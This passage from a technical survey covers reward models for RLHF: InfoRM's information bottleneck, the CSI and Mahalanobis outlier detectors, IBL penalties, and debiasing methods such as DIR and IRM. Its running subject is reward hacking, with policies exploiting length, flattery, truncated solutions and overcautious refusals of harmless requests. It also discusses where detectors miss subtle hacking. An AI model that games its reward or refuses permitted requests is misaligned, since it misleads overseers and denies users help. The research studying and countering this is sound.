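A KL penalty improved results with the ordinary proxy up to a weight of 0.001. Larger weights limited the policy's improvement, and the result didn't match InfoRM's at any weight. The researchers also trained policies on prompts from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks that weren't in the proxies' training data. The final gold score dropped sharply with the ordinary proxy but stayed relatively stable with InfoRM. The gold model was trained on AlpacaFarm too, so its Flan scores are a less certain substitute for human judgments. The main comparison included an ensemble of reward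 models, but the tests of proxy size and unfamiliar prompts did not.

Randomly flipped labels are a fairly easy test for a bottleneck. They follow no pattern, so a reward model can fit them only by memorising examples, which is harder when it can keep just a few bits about each response. Annotators who consistently prefer lists or long answers produce errors that do follow a pattern, and a few bits are enough to learn it.

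### Comparison with KL penalties, ensembles and weight averaging

The second experiment used real human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, collected by Anthropic. Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, was both the starting policy and the base of the reward models. A separate run used summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the finished policies' responses and saw each pair in both orders.

On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model, tied 33.5% and lost 12.0%. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for this and other comparisons. The ensemble averages the scores that several reward models give a response and accounts for how much they disagree. WARM instead averages the weights of several trained reward models to make a single model.

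| InfoRM's lead over | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 42.5 | 40.9 | 21.6 | 58.8 |
| Standard, with KL penalty | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 | 58.8 |
| Ensemble | 19.3 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 50.9 |
| WARM | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 44.8 |

AlpacaFarm is the only column with prompts from outside the training data. InfoRM's lead over each opponent is smallest there, and its lead over WARM almost disappears, although the simulation had suggested that a bottleneck would help most on unfamiliar prompts. InfoRM has the practical advantage of needing only one reward model. It can also be combined with WARM, and the combination beat WARM alone by 16.8 points on AlpacaFarm.

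GPT-4 judged these responses, with no human raters. Its known bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain the result, because InfoRM's policies wrote shorter answers than policies trained on the standard reward model. But GPT-4's judgments may differ from people's in other ways.

### Shorter answers as evidence of filtering

Miao and colleagues also use those shorter answers as evidence that the bottleneck removes irrelevant information. On a dozen sets of prompts, policies trained on the standard reward model wrote much longer answers on average during training than policies trained on InfoRM. The researchers also give examples in which the InfoRM policy answered harmless questions that the other policy refused out of excessive caution.

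This evidence is indirect because the claim is about what $S$ contains, while the experiment measured what a policy wrote. A direct test would be to predict a response's length from $S$, or to score short and long versions of the same correct answer, as Fein and colleagues did with mathematics problems. Without such a test, the same result could come from a reward model that ignores length or from one that favours short answers, as several of their models did.

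### Hacked responses as outliers

InfoRM can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues plotted its representations of responses from before and after policy training and asked GPT-4 to mark the hacked ones. Most of the hacked responses lay far from those of the starting policy. In a standard reward model, whose representations are more spread out, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

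To turn this into a number, they defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). A program groups the trained policy's responses into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_n$ in InfoRM's latent space (the space of possible values of $S$). It finds the centre of each cluster and the distance $d_i$ from that centre to the nearest response of the starting policy. Then

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|C_i|\,d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in the cluster. Suppose 90 responses form a cluster 0.1 units from the nearest original response, and 10 repetitive ones form a cluster 8 units away. The CSI is 89, and 80 of that comes from the repetitive responses.

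When a policy trained on the standard reward model answered Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, its CSI jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM it remained low. The researchers saw similar jumps on other sets of prompts, 16 in all, and suggest stopping training when the latest change in CSI is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes. This check can also be used on a policy training with a different reward model, by passing its responses through InfoRM's encoder.

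The printed program could miss some hacked responses. Its clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, gives all isolated points the same label, and the program treats them as one cluster. If hacked responses scatter in different directions, that cluster's centre may fall among the ordinary responses and add little to the CSI.

A more serious limitation is the criteria GPT-4 used to label responses as hacked. Its instructions list severe repetition, refusal of harmless requests out of excessive caution, and drifting off topic, which are all conspicuous failures. A fluent reply that promises a hotel guest parking without checking shows none of them, so GPT-4 would label it normal, and in latent space it may well be close to replies that promise parking after checking. The published plots therefore support using CSI to detect policies that have visibly broken down, but they give little evidence about whether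 it detects flattery or confident mistakes.

Compression can also make detection harder. Suppose length and useful facts always go together in the original responses. A long reply with no facts breaks that pattern, so it will be an outlier if $S$ records both properties. But if the bottleneck has kept only length, which predicts the labels just as well, the padded reply will look the same in $S$ as an informative reply of the same length.

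### From an alarm to a penalty

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced CSI with a measure based on the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance of a point from the centre of a cloud, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction:

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ come from the starting policy's responses. If those responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. On AlpacaFarm prompts, this distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest, while the groups overlapped heavily with Euclidean distance, which CSI uses.

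If the original representations follow a Gaussian distribution, $D_M^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. For representations of 128 numbers, it averages 128 and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses beyond that threshold. The threshold doesn't guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate, because Miao and colleagues first discard extreme original responses so that the rest fit a Gaussian better, and they apply a mapping that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish.

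They also put the distance into the policy's reward, as a penalty called information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL):

$$\hat r(x)-\gamma\,D_M(s)$$

A KL penalty depends on how much more likely the policy has made its responses, whatever they contain, while IBL depends on where a response lies in latent space. A policy can therefore start using a rare but sensible kind of reply with little penalty from IBL if InfoRM represents it much like ordinary replies. IBL also gives little penalty to the unchecked promise of parking if InfoRM can't distinguish it from an honest one.

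### Is IBL a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues argue that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the lowest reward consistent with the data. Suppose the reward is linear, $\theta^{\top}s$, and the preference data place the true $\theta$ within a distance $\sqrt B$ of the estimate $\hat\theta$, measured using $\Sigma$. The lowest possible reward for a response is then

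$$\min_{\theta}\;\theta^{\top}s=\hat\theta^{\top}s-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s}$$

Measuring $s$ from the average original response instead of from zero turns the last term into IBL, with $\gamma=\sqrt B$. The more unusual a response is, the less information the data provide about its reward, and the larger the policy's penalty for producing it.

The derivation needs assumptions that the experiments don't meet. It assumes a linear scoring network, but InfoRM's isn't linear. It also treats preferred and rejected responses as independent draws from the starting policy, but the two answer the same prompt, and the responses in Anthropic's data came from other models. Finally, it picks the worst reward separately for each response, which is stricter than finding one worst reward for the whole policy. The result is better read as a reason why IBL might work than as a guarantee.

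The linear case also exposes a weakness. When a policy moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest, each unit of Mahalanobis distance increases the reward by one standard deviation of the original responses' rewards and the penalty by $\gamma$. If that standard deviation is larger than $\gamma$, the penalty never stops the move, however far it goes; if it is smaller, the policy gains nothing by moving. At the recommended $\gamma$ of 0.1, IBL probably does much less to restrain changes that bring large reward increases, including severe reward hacking, than changes that bring small ones.

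### Results with four language models

The 2025 experiments used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The outlier pattern appeared with all four models on 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 compared the policies on four of those sets. The table shows leads in percentage points on the two of those four that came from Anthropic. "KL baseline" means a standard reward model with a KL penalty.

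| Model | InfoRM over KL baseline: helpful | Harmless | InfoRM with IBL over KL baseline: helpful | Harmless | InfoRM with IBL over InfoRM with KL: helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 54.5 | 6.5 | 56.7 | 26.7 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
| Mistral | 61.4 | 4.7 | 67.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 47.4 | −8.1 | 53.5 | 6.8 | 34.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 | 51.0 | −2.2 | 64.3 | 23.3 | 45.6 | 6.0 |

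On the harmlessness prompts, the bottleneck alone was no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty, and it was slightly worse with two models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that InfoRM's policies still declined late in training on these prompts. Adding IBL to InfoRM fixed most of this, but so did adding a KL penalty instead, which came within about 6 points of IBL.

InfoRM's large leads on helpfulness prompts partly reflect a KL penalty that was too strong for those prompts. With Llama 3, InfoRM led the standard reward model by 20.4 points when the standard model had no penalty and by 51.0 when it had one, so the penalty made the baseline much worse. With Llama 2, the lead grew from 44.6 to 54.5. All the policies were trained on an equal mixture of helpful and harmless prompts, and a KL weight strong enough for one kind of prompt may restrict the policy too much on the other. A fairer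 comparison would let the weight differ between the two kinds.

Results for the other baselines also changed. In 2024, WARM came closest to InfoRM on helpfulness prompts, 15.6 points behind. In 2025 it was 27 to 49 points behind, further than any of three kinds of ensemble. Neither WARM nor the ensembles had a KL penalty in these tests. The mixture of prompts may account for some of the change, because the 2025 paper repeats the 2024 figures almost exactly for what it calls a low-risk setting, with two helpful prompts for every harmless one. In that setting, IBL improved on plain InfoRM by only 2.3 points on helpful prompts and 8.7 on harmless ones.

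MOP stayed low in all the runs with InfoRM and IBL. This is weak evidence for IBL, because IBL trains the policy to reduce the same distance that MOP measures. MOP is more informative about policies trained without IBL. Using it to decide when to stop training on a standard reward model produced a better policy than training with a KL penalty.

InfoRM and the standard reward model were about equally accurate on preference pairs from Anthropic's held-out data. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate with every language model, by 2 points on average. The smallest gains, 0.4 to 1.2 points, were on RM-Bench. Yet a reward model that had stopped relying on spurious features ought to gain most there, because the benchmark's hard pairs set content against style.

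These experiments changed only the prompts, so the policies answered new questions. The experiments did not change the simulated user, as Shi and colleagues did, or move the reward from one dialogue task to another.

### Tests by developers of rival methods

Two other groups have used InfoRM as a baseline for their own reward models. Both groups' models look better if InfoRM does badly, so the results in its favour are more convincing.

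In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some training responses, then tested reward models on pairs in which only the worse response had it. They tried nine mixtures, varying how many training pairs they altered and how often the preferred response got the phrase. InfoRM was more accurate than a standard reward model in all nine, by 0.2 to 4.6 percentage points. In the most heavily biased mixture, both models were 86.4% accurate on unaltered pairs, but on altered pairs InfoRM scored 84.0% and the standard model 79.7%.

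Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher version of this test in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They put a stock opening phrase on 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They also added it to 30% of test responses, whether people had preferred them or not. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and InfoRM lost 4.0.

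It is unclear why InfoRM resisted the phrase. A reward model that chose the response with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would get 80% of the altered training pairs right, while the standard model got 70.6% right on clean test data. The phrase is therefore highly predictive, and it takes very few bits to represent, so the bottleneck's objective favors keeping it. Li and colleagues object more generally that compression "cannot guarantee" the removal of a bias.

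Without an added phrase, InfoRM's advantage on unfamiliar data mostly disappeared. Yang and colleagues trained both reward models on Anthropic's preferences and tested them on four other dialogue datasets. InfoRM averaged 59.8% and the standard model 59.7%, with InfoRM ahead on two datasets and behind on the other two. The policy results favored InfoRM somewhat more. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, Yang and colleagues' own method led the standard model's policy by 35.2 points on unfamiliar prompts and InfoRM's by 19.2. This suggests that InfoRM's policy was better than the standard model's, although nobody compared them directly.

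Li and colleagues trained policies from two starting models and averaged their scores on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Training with InfoRM barely changed the averages, which went from 62.83 to 62.80 for one model and from 55.68 to 55.34 for the other. Training with an openly available Skywork reward model raised them to 63.31 and 56.94. The tests don't measure conversation quality, so these results can't contradict the GPT-4 comparisons, but they show no wider benefit from InfoRM.

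The mathematics result is the most damaging. Yang and colleagues checked the final answers, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. They used the settings Miao and colleagues recommend, 128 numbers and $\beta=0.1$. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy | Familiar problem sets | Unfamiliar problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard reward model | 67.8 | 83.1 |
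| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |

This was hard to predict from InfoRM's accuracy on preference pairs, which was 66.1% on the familiar problems, compared with 67.9% for the standard reward model. During policy training, however, its predicted reward and the policy's real accuracy diverged sharply. The policy had begun to write truncated solutions, many without the final answer in the required format.

Yang and colleagues also found that the baseline reward models tended to score longer solutions lower, which would reward a policy for stopping early. The bottleneck may have added to the problem. If nearly all the training solutions, right and wrong, were complete, completeness didn't help predict which was preferred, and nothing in training would have led InfoRM to represent it. The policy could then drop the final answer without losing reward. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the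 shorter chat responses in Miao and colleagues' experiments aren't always a good sign.

A different $\beta$ might have avoided the collapse. Miao and colleagues chose 0.1 based on chat experiments, and Yang and colleagues kept it for mathematics. MOP is meant to help choose $\beta$, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure it, so we don't know whether the truncated solutions would have shown up as outliers.

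## Removing named biases, and why compression alone may keep them

Li and colleagues doubt that compression reliably removes a bias, because nothing in InfoRM's training objective refers to length, flattery or any other particular bias. Their own method, DIR, requires the developer to name the bias first.

### Which feature a bottleneck drops first

To illustrate the objection, suppose a reward model has to predict whether a reply is labelled good or bad from two yes-or-no features, and the two labels are equally common. The genuine feature is whether the reply answers a hotel guest's question, and it matches the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature is whether the reply contains a list, and it matches the label 90% of the time in the training data. The two features are independent given the label.

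| Bits | Spurious feature | Genuine feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the label, $I(S;Y)$ | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.636 |
| Other information, $I(X;S\mid Y)$ | 0.469 | 0.722 | 1.191 |

The spurious feature does better on both rows. Because it follows the label more closely, it also carries less information that the label doesn't already give. Once the representation contains it, adding the genuine feature gains only 0.105 bits about the label and costs 0.722 bits. If the encoder can only keep or drop whole features, it keeps the genuine one only when

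$$\beta<\frac{0.105}{0.722}\approx 0.145$$

Above that value, the genuine feature goes first, and the spurious one stays until $\beta$ passes 1.13.

Suppose the reward model moves to a domain where lists have nothing to do with quality. A model that kept only the spurious feature is right 50% of the time, whereas one that kept only the genuine feature would be right 80% of the time. A model that kept both is also right only 50% of the time, because the list determines its prediction whenever the two features disagree. Keeping both still matters for training a policy. If the reward is the log-odds of a good label, a model with both features gives 2.8 points for answering the question and 4.4 for adding a list, while a model with only the spurious feature gives nothing for answering the question.

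InfoRM's recommended $\beta$ of 0.1 is just below the threshold in this example. If the genuine feature matched the label only 75% of the time, the threshold would be 0.086, and an encoder trained with InfoRM's setting would drop the feature. Real encoders can keep a noisy version of a feature instead of dropping it, so these thresholds are only a guide.

By the same calculation, the bottleneck can remove a spurious feature that is weak. If lists match the label only 55% of the time, adding them to the genuine feature gains less than 0.005 bits about the label but requires encoding another 0.993. Any $\beta$ above 0.005 therefore removes lists, and the genuine feature is kept up to 0.385. Removing such weak features is useful even though each one hardly affects accuracy, because a policy could earn 0.4 points from one and 4.0 points from ten independent ones, which is more than it would earn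 by answering the question.

### Two explanations for the same data

A better compression objective wouldn't solve the problem of a strong spurious feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes coloured digits whose shape matches the label 75% of the time and whose colour matches it 85% of the time. Shape could be the genuine feature, with colour matching the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Or colour could be genuine, with shape matching 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Once the halves are mixed, both explanations produce the same data. A method trained only on the mixed digits and labels will therefore learn the same thing in both cases, and be wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general, so finding the genuine features always takes further information or assumptions.

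They built both versions and tested several methods on new digits, in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL guesses how to divide the data from an ordinary model's errors, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was given the true division.

| Accuracy (%) | Shape is genuine | Colour is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
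| IRM | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL assumes that an ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. It works when shape is the genuine feature because that assumption happens to be true there. Only IRM did well in both cases.

### Features that predict equally well in every domain

IRM looks for a representation whose best predictor is the same in every training environment, which for dialogue could mean every domain or corpus. Suppose the 90% figure for lists is an average of 95% in conversations about hotels and 85% in conversations about trains, while answering the question matches the label 80% of the time in both. The best predictor would then weight lists differently in each domain, so IRM drops lists and keeps the genuine feature, which is whether the response answers the question.

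Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that whether a bottleneck is enough without this comparison depends on whether the spurious feature adds information about the label beyond the genuine features. In their first example, the genuine feature fully determines the label, and the spurious feature is an unreliable copy of the genuine one. Keeping both takes more information and predicts no better, so a bottleneck keeps only the genuine feature. In their second example, the label depends on two genuine features and some noise, and the spurious feature copies the label with less noise than that. It predicts the label better than the genuine features do and takes one bit instead of two, so a bottleneck would exclude the genuine features.

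This helps explain why randomly flipped labels were an easy test for InfoRM. But when annotators like flattery for its own sake, flattery predicts their choices even between equally good replies, so a bottleneck can keep it.

To cover both cases, Ahuja and colleagues combine the two ideas in one loss:

$$\sum_{e}\Big(R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}_{w=1}+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big)$$

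Here $R^e(\Phi)$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. The second term is large if scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment. The third term uses the variance of the output as a simple stand-in for the information it carries.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour adds nothing to shape | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
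| Digits, colour adds information | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Photographs, Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Photographs, COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on digits match the theory fairly well, although the bottleneck alone helped more than expected in the second row. On both sets of photographs, the bottleneck alone beat the combination.

The proofs cover only linear models, and Ahuja and colleagues didn't test reward models. The proofs' conditions would also be hard to meet in dialogue. When the spurious feature adds information, the proof requires more than twice as many environments as there are numbers in the input. An input of 128 numbers would need at least 257 environments, and MultiWOZ has seven domains. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee good classification if the genuine features take values that never occurred in training.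 A request for parking would be such a case for a reward learned only from dialogues about restaurants and trains.

### How DIR penalises a named bias

DIR needs only one domain, but the developer has to label the bias in every training pair. Let $X$ be a prompt with two responses, $V$ the reward model's verdict on which is better, and $B$ the named attribute, such as which response is longer. DIR aims to maximise

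$$I(V;X)-\lambda\,I(V;B)$$

The ordinary preference loss gives a lower bound on the first term, so that part of training stays the same. For the second term, DIR uses the internal state $H$ from which the model computes its scores. The verdict can't carry more information about $B$ than $H$ does, so limiting $I(H;B)$ also limits $I(V;B)$. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict $B$ from $H$, and its predictions give a contrastive upper bound:

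$$I(H;B)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log q(b\mid h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log q(b\mid h)\big]$$

The first average uses each pair's own attribute, and the second uses attributes taken at random from the batch. If $H$ contains no information about length, the two averages are equal and the bound is zero. Suppose instead that the preferred response is longer in half the pairs, and that the classifier is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The bound is then 1.27 bits, although the classifier's predictions carry only 0.53 bits of information about length.

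An untrained classifier that always answers 50% also gives zero, whatever $H$ contains, so the bound is valid only if the classifier is good enough. DIR therefore updates both networks in turn on each batch. It first subtracts the rejected response's internal state from the preferred one's and updates the classifier to predict $B$ from the difference. It then updates the reward model to reduce the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the bound. Li and colleagues' printed loss has a minus sign before the bound, which would encourage the reward model to store more information about the bias, but their results suggest that their code used the correct sign.

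### DIR's results for length, flattery and format

On RM-Bench, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, so most of the correlation remained. The standard model had learned to favor longer responses even though the preferred responses in its training data were on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones.

Li and colleagues also used DIR to train the two starting models whose averages on nine general tests had barely changed with InfoRM. With Llama 3.1, DIR raised the average from 62.8 to 66.2. Most of this gain came from the TriviaQA test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. A simple length penalty also raised TriviaQA accuracy, to 47.2%, so the gain there is weak evidence for DIR in particular. Without TriviaQA, DIR's lead over InfoRM shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7. With the other starting model, DIR led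 InfoRM by 3.7 points even without TriviaQA.

DIR also did better than InfoRM in conversation. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations judged by a language model, DIR's two policies beat their starting models 56.3% and 56.9% of the time, compared with 46.9% and 51.9% for InfoRM's.

The test with the planted phrase "Yes, you are right." measures more directly what naming a bias adds. Across the nine training mixtures, InfoRM was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a standard reward model. DIR was another 1.7 points more accurate than InfoRM and beat it in eight of the nine mixtures. InfoRM therefore achieved more than half of DIR's gain over the standard model, even though compression alone isn't guaranteed to remove the bias.

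To test formatting bias, Li and colleagues took 71,600 preference pairs and added others, about 2% of the data, whose labels wrongly favoured bold text or lists. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the biased pairs reduced the bias just as much, but the resulting model did worse on all four parts of RewardBench. The experiment didn't include InfoRM.

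A developer can target two biases at once by adding a second classifier, but the corrections interfere somewhat. In one mixture, accuracy on pairs with the planted phrase was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% when DIR targeted only flattery, and 84.4% when it targeted both flattery and length.

### When the penalty is too strong

Li and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 for length and chose 1. At 10, the correlation with length fell furthest, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply, which they call over-correction.

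In the hypothetical example, lists and answered questions both tend to accompany good labels, so whether a reply answers the question carries 0.173 bits about whether it has a list. A penalty on information about lists therefore also penalizes the genuine feature. If the model again has to keep or drop whole features, DIR's objective keeps both when $\lambda$ is below 0.43, only the genuine one between 0.43 and 1.6, and neither above 1.6. Naming the bias can thus preserve the genuine feature that compression would drop, but only if the penalty isn't too strong.

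The strong penalty looks better on RM-Bench. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on the hard pairs, where the better response is plainer, but lowered it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy pairs, where the better response is more elaborate. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both kinds of pair, so by this measure the strong penalty hadn't removed all of the bias. Whether 10 is too high depends on how often longer answers are better in the conversations where the reward will be used.

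### Separating the features of a text

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate a text's genuine features from its spurious ones before training a reward model. They assume that hidden features $Z$ produce each text $T$, and that $T$ determines $Z$. They use a measurable proxy $B$ for the bias, such as length, and call the features that depend on $B$ spurious and those independent of $B$, written $Z_C$, genuine.

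Their first theorem is that a model recovers $Z_C$ if it reproduces the joint distribution of $T$ and $B$ and its estimate $\hat Z_C$ is independent of $B$. The estimate may differ from $Z_C$ in scale or arrangement, but it contains the same information. The main condition is that $B$ affects the spurious features strongly enough that every event that depends on them becomes more or less likely under some change in $B$.

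The definition of "genuine" is a serious restriction. If longer hotel replies tend to contain more useful facts, the number of facts depends on length, so the method treats the number of facts as spurious. The theorem suits cases where annotators like a feature for its own sake and that feature is unrelated to quality.

A second theorem doesn't need $B$ but needs several labellers. It assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the features, that every labeller uses all the genuine features, and that no spurious feature is common to all labellers. The genuine features are then the ones all labellers share. If one labeller likes useful facts and long replies, and another likes useful facts and lists, only useful facts count as genuine. But if every labeller likes long replies, length counts as genuine too. The labellers' weights must also vary enough, which takes at least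 as many labellers as there are hidden features.

In practice, Ng and colleagues train a variational autoencoder by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(T\mid\hat Z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z\mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z\mid B)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C,B)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the text. The second keeps the estimated features close to a prior that, unlike InfoRM's, can change with $B$. HSIC measures statistical dependence, so the last term pushes $\hat Z_C$ towards independence from the bias. A second network then learns the reward from $\hat Z_C$ alone.

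On artificial data with known hidden features, the true and estimated features predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery. The text experiments used BERT and GPT-2, two small, old models. In one experiment, the researchers made the phrase "Yes, you are right." four times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones, then varied this link in the test data. In the other, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each reward model's lowest accuracy as these links changed.

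| Lowest accuracy (%) | Planted phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 47 | 31 |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

The method was more robust, but 60% to 63% accuracy is still poor for a choice between two answers. The phrase test also breaks the theorem's assumption, because correctness depends on the phrase in the training data.

Separating the features seems to explain only part of the improvement. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used all the autoencoder's features, including the spurious ones, already had a lowest accuracy of 55%. Using only $\hat Z_C$ raised this to 60% and reduced a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. Ng and colleagues didn't test the multi-labeller version on text or train any policies.

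### What a developer has to know in advance

Some newer methods are also meant to remove biases that nobody has named. Yang and colleagues split the representation into two parts and compute the score from only the first, which has an information bottleneck. An adversary learns to predict people's choices from the second part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the prediction. In the hypothetical example, lists are the best predictor of the label, so this training would remove information about lists from the second part and leave it in the first, which sets the score. Yang and colleagues nonetheless report that their model is less sensitive to length and flattery than other models.

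*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports less reliance on length, without naming length as a bias. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the new model's scores correlated less with length than a standard reward model's, which had a correlation of 0.488. These results are consistent with Lin and colleagues' proof, because a method can succeed without extra information when its assumptions suit the data, as EIIL did when shape was the genuine feature.

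| Method | What the developer supplies besides preferences | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM; Yang and colleagues | Nothing | Spurious features that predict choices well |
| DIR | The bias in every training pair | Biases nobody named |
| Shinoda and colleagues | A program that measures each bias, and 500 examples | Biases nobody named |
| Ng and colleagues, first theorem | A measure of the bias in every text | Biases nobody named |
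| Ng and colleagues, second theorem | Which labeller made each judgement | Biases that all labellers share |
| IRM, with or without a bottleneck | The domain of every example | Biases that are equally strong in every domain |

Naming a bias is easy when a program can measure it, as with length, but each further bias adds work. For each of five biases, Shinoda and colleagues chose from seven options for how many neurons to adjust. That made 16,807 combinations, of which they tried 100. Developers also have to anticipate each bias, and few would have thought to name goblins before OpenAI found that one of its rewards favoured them.

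Using domain labels doesn't require identifying the bias in advance, and dialogue corpora such as MultiWOZ often include these labels already. Comparing domains could expose a reward that favours short conversations only because single-domain bookings are quick, but not one that favours confident, unchecked promises if people rewarded them equally in every domain.
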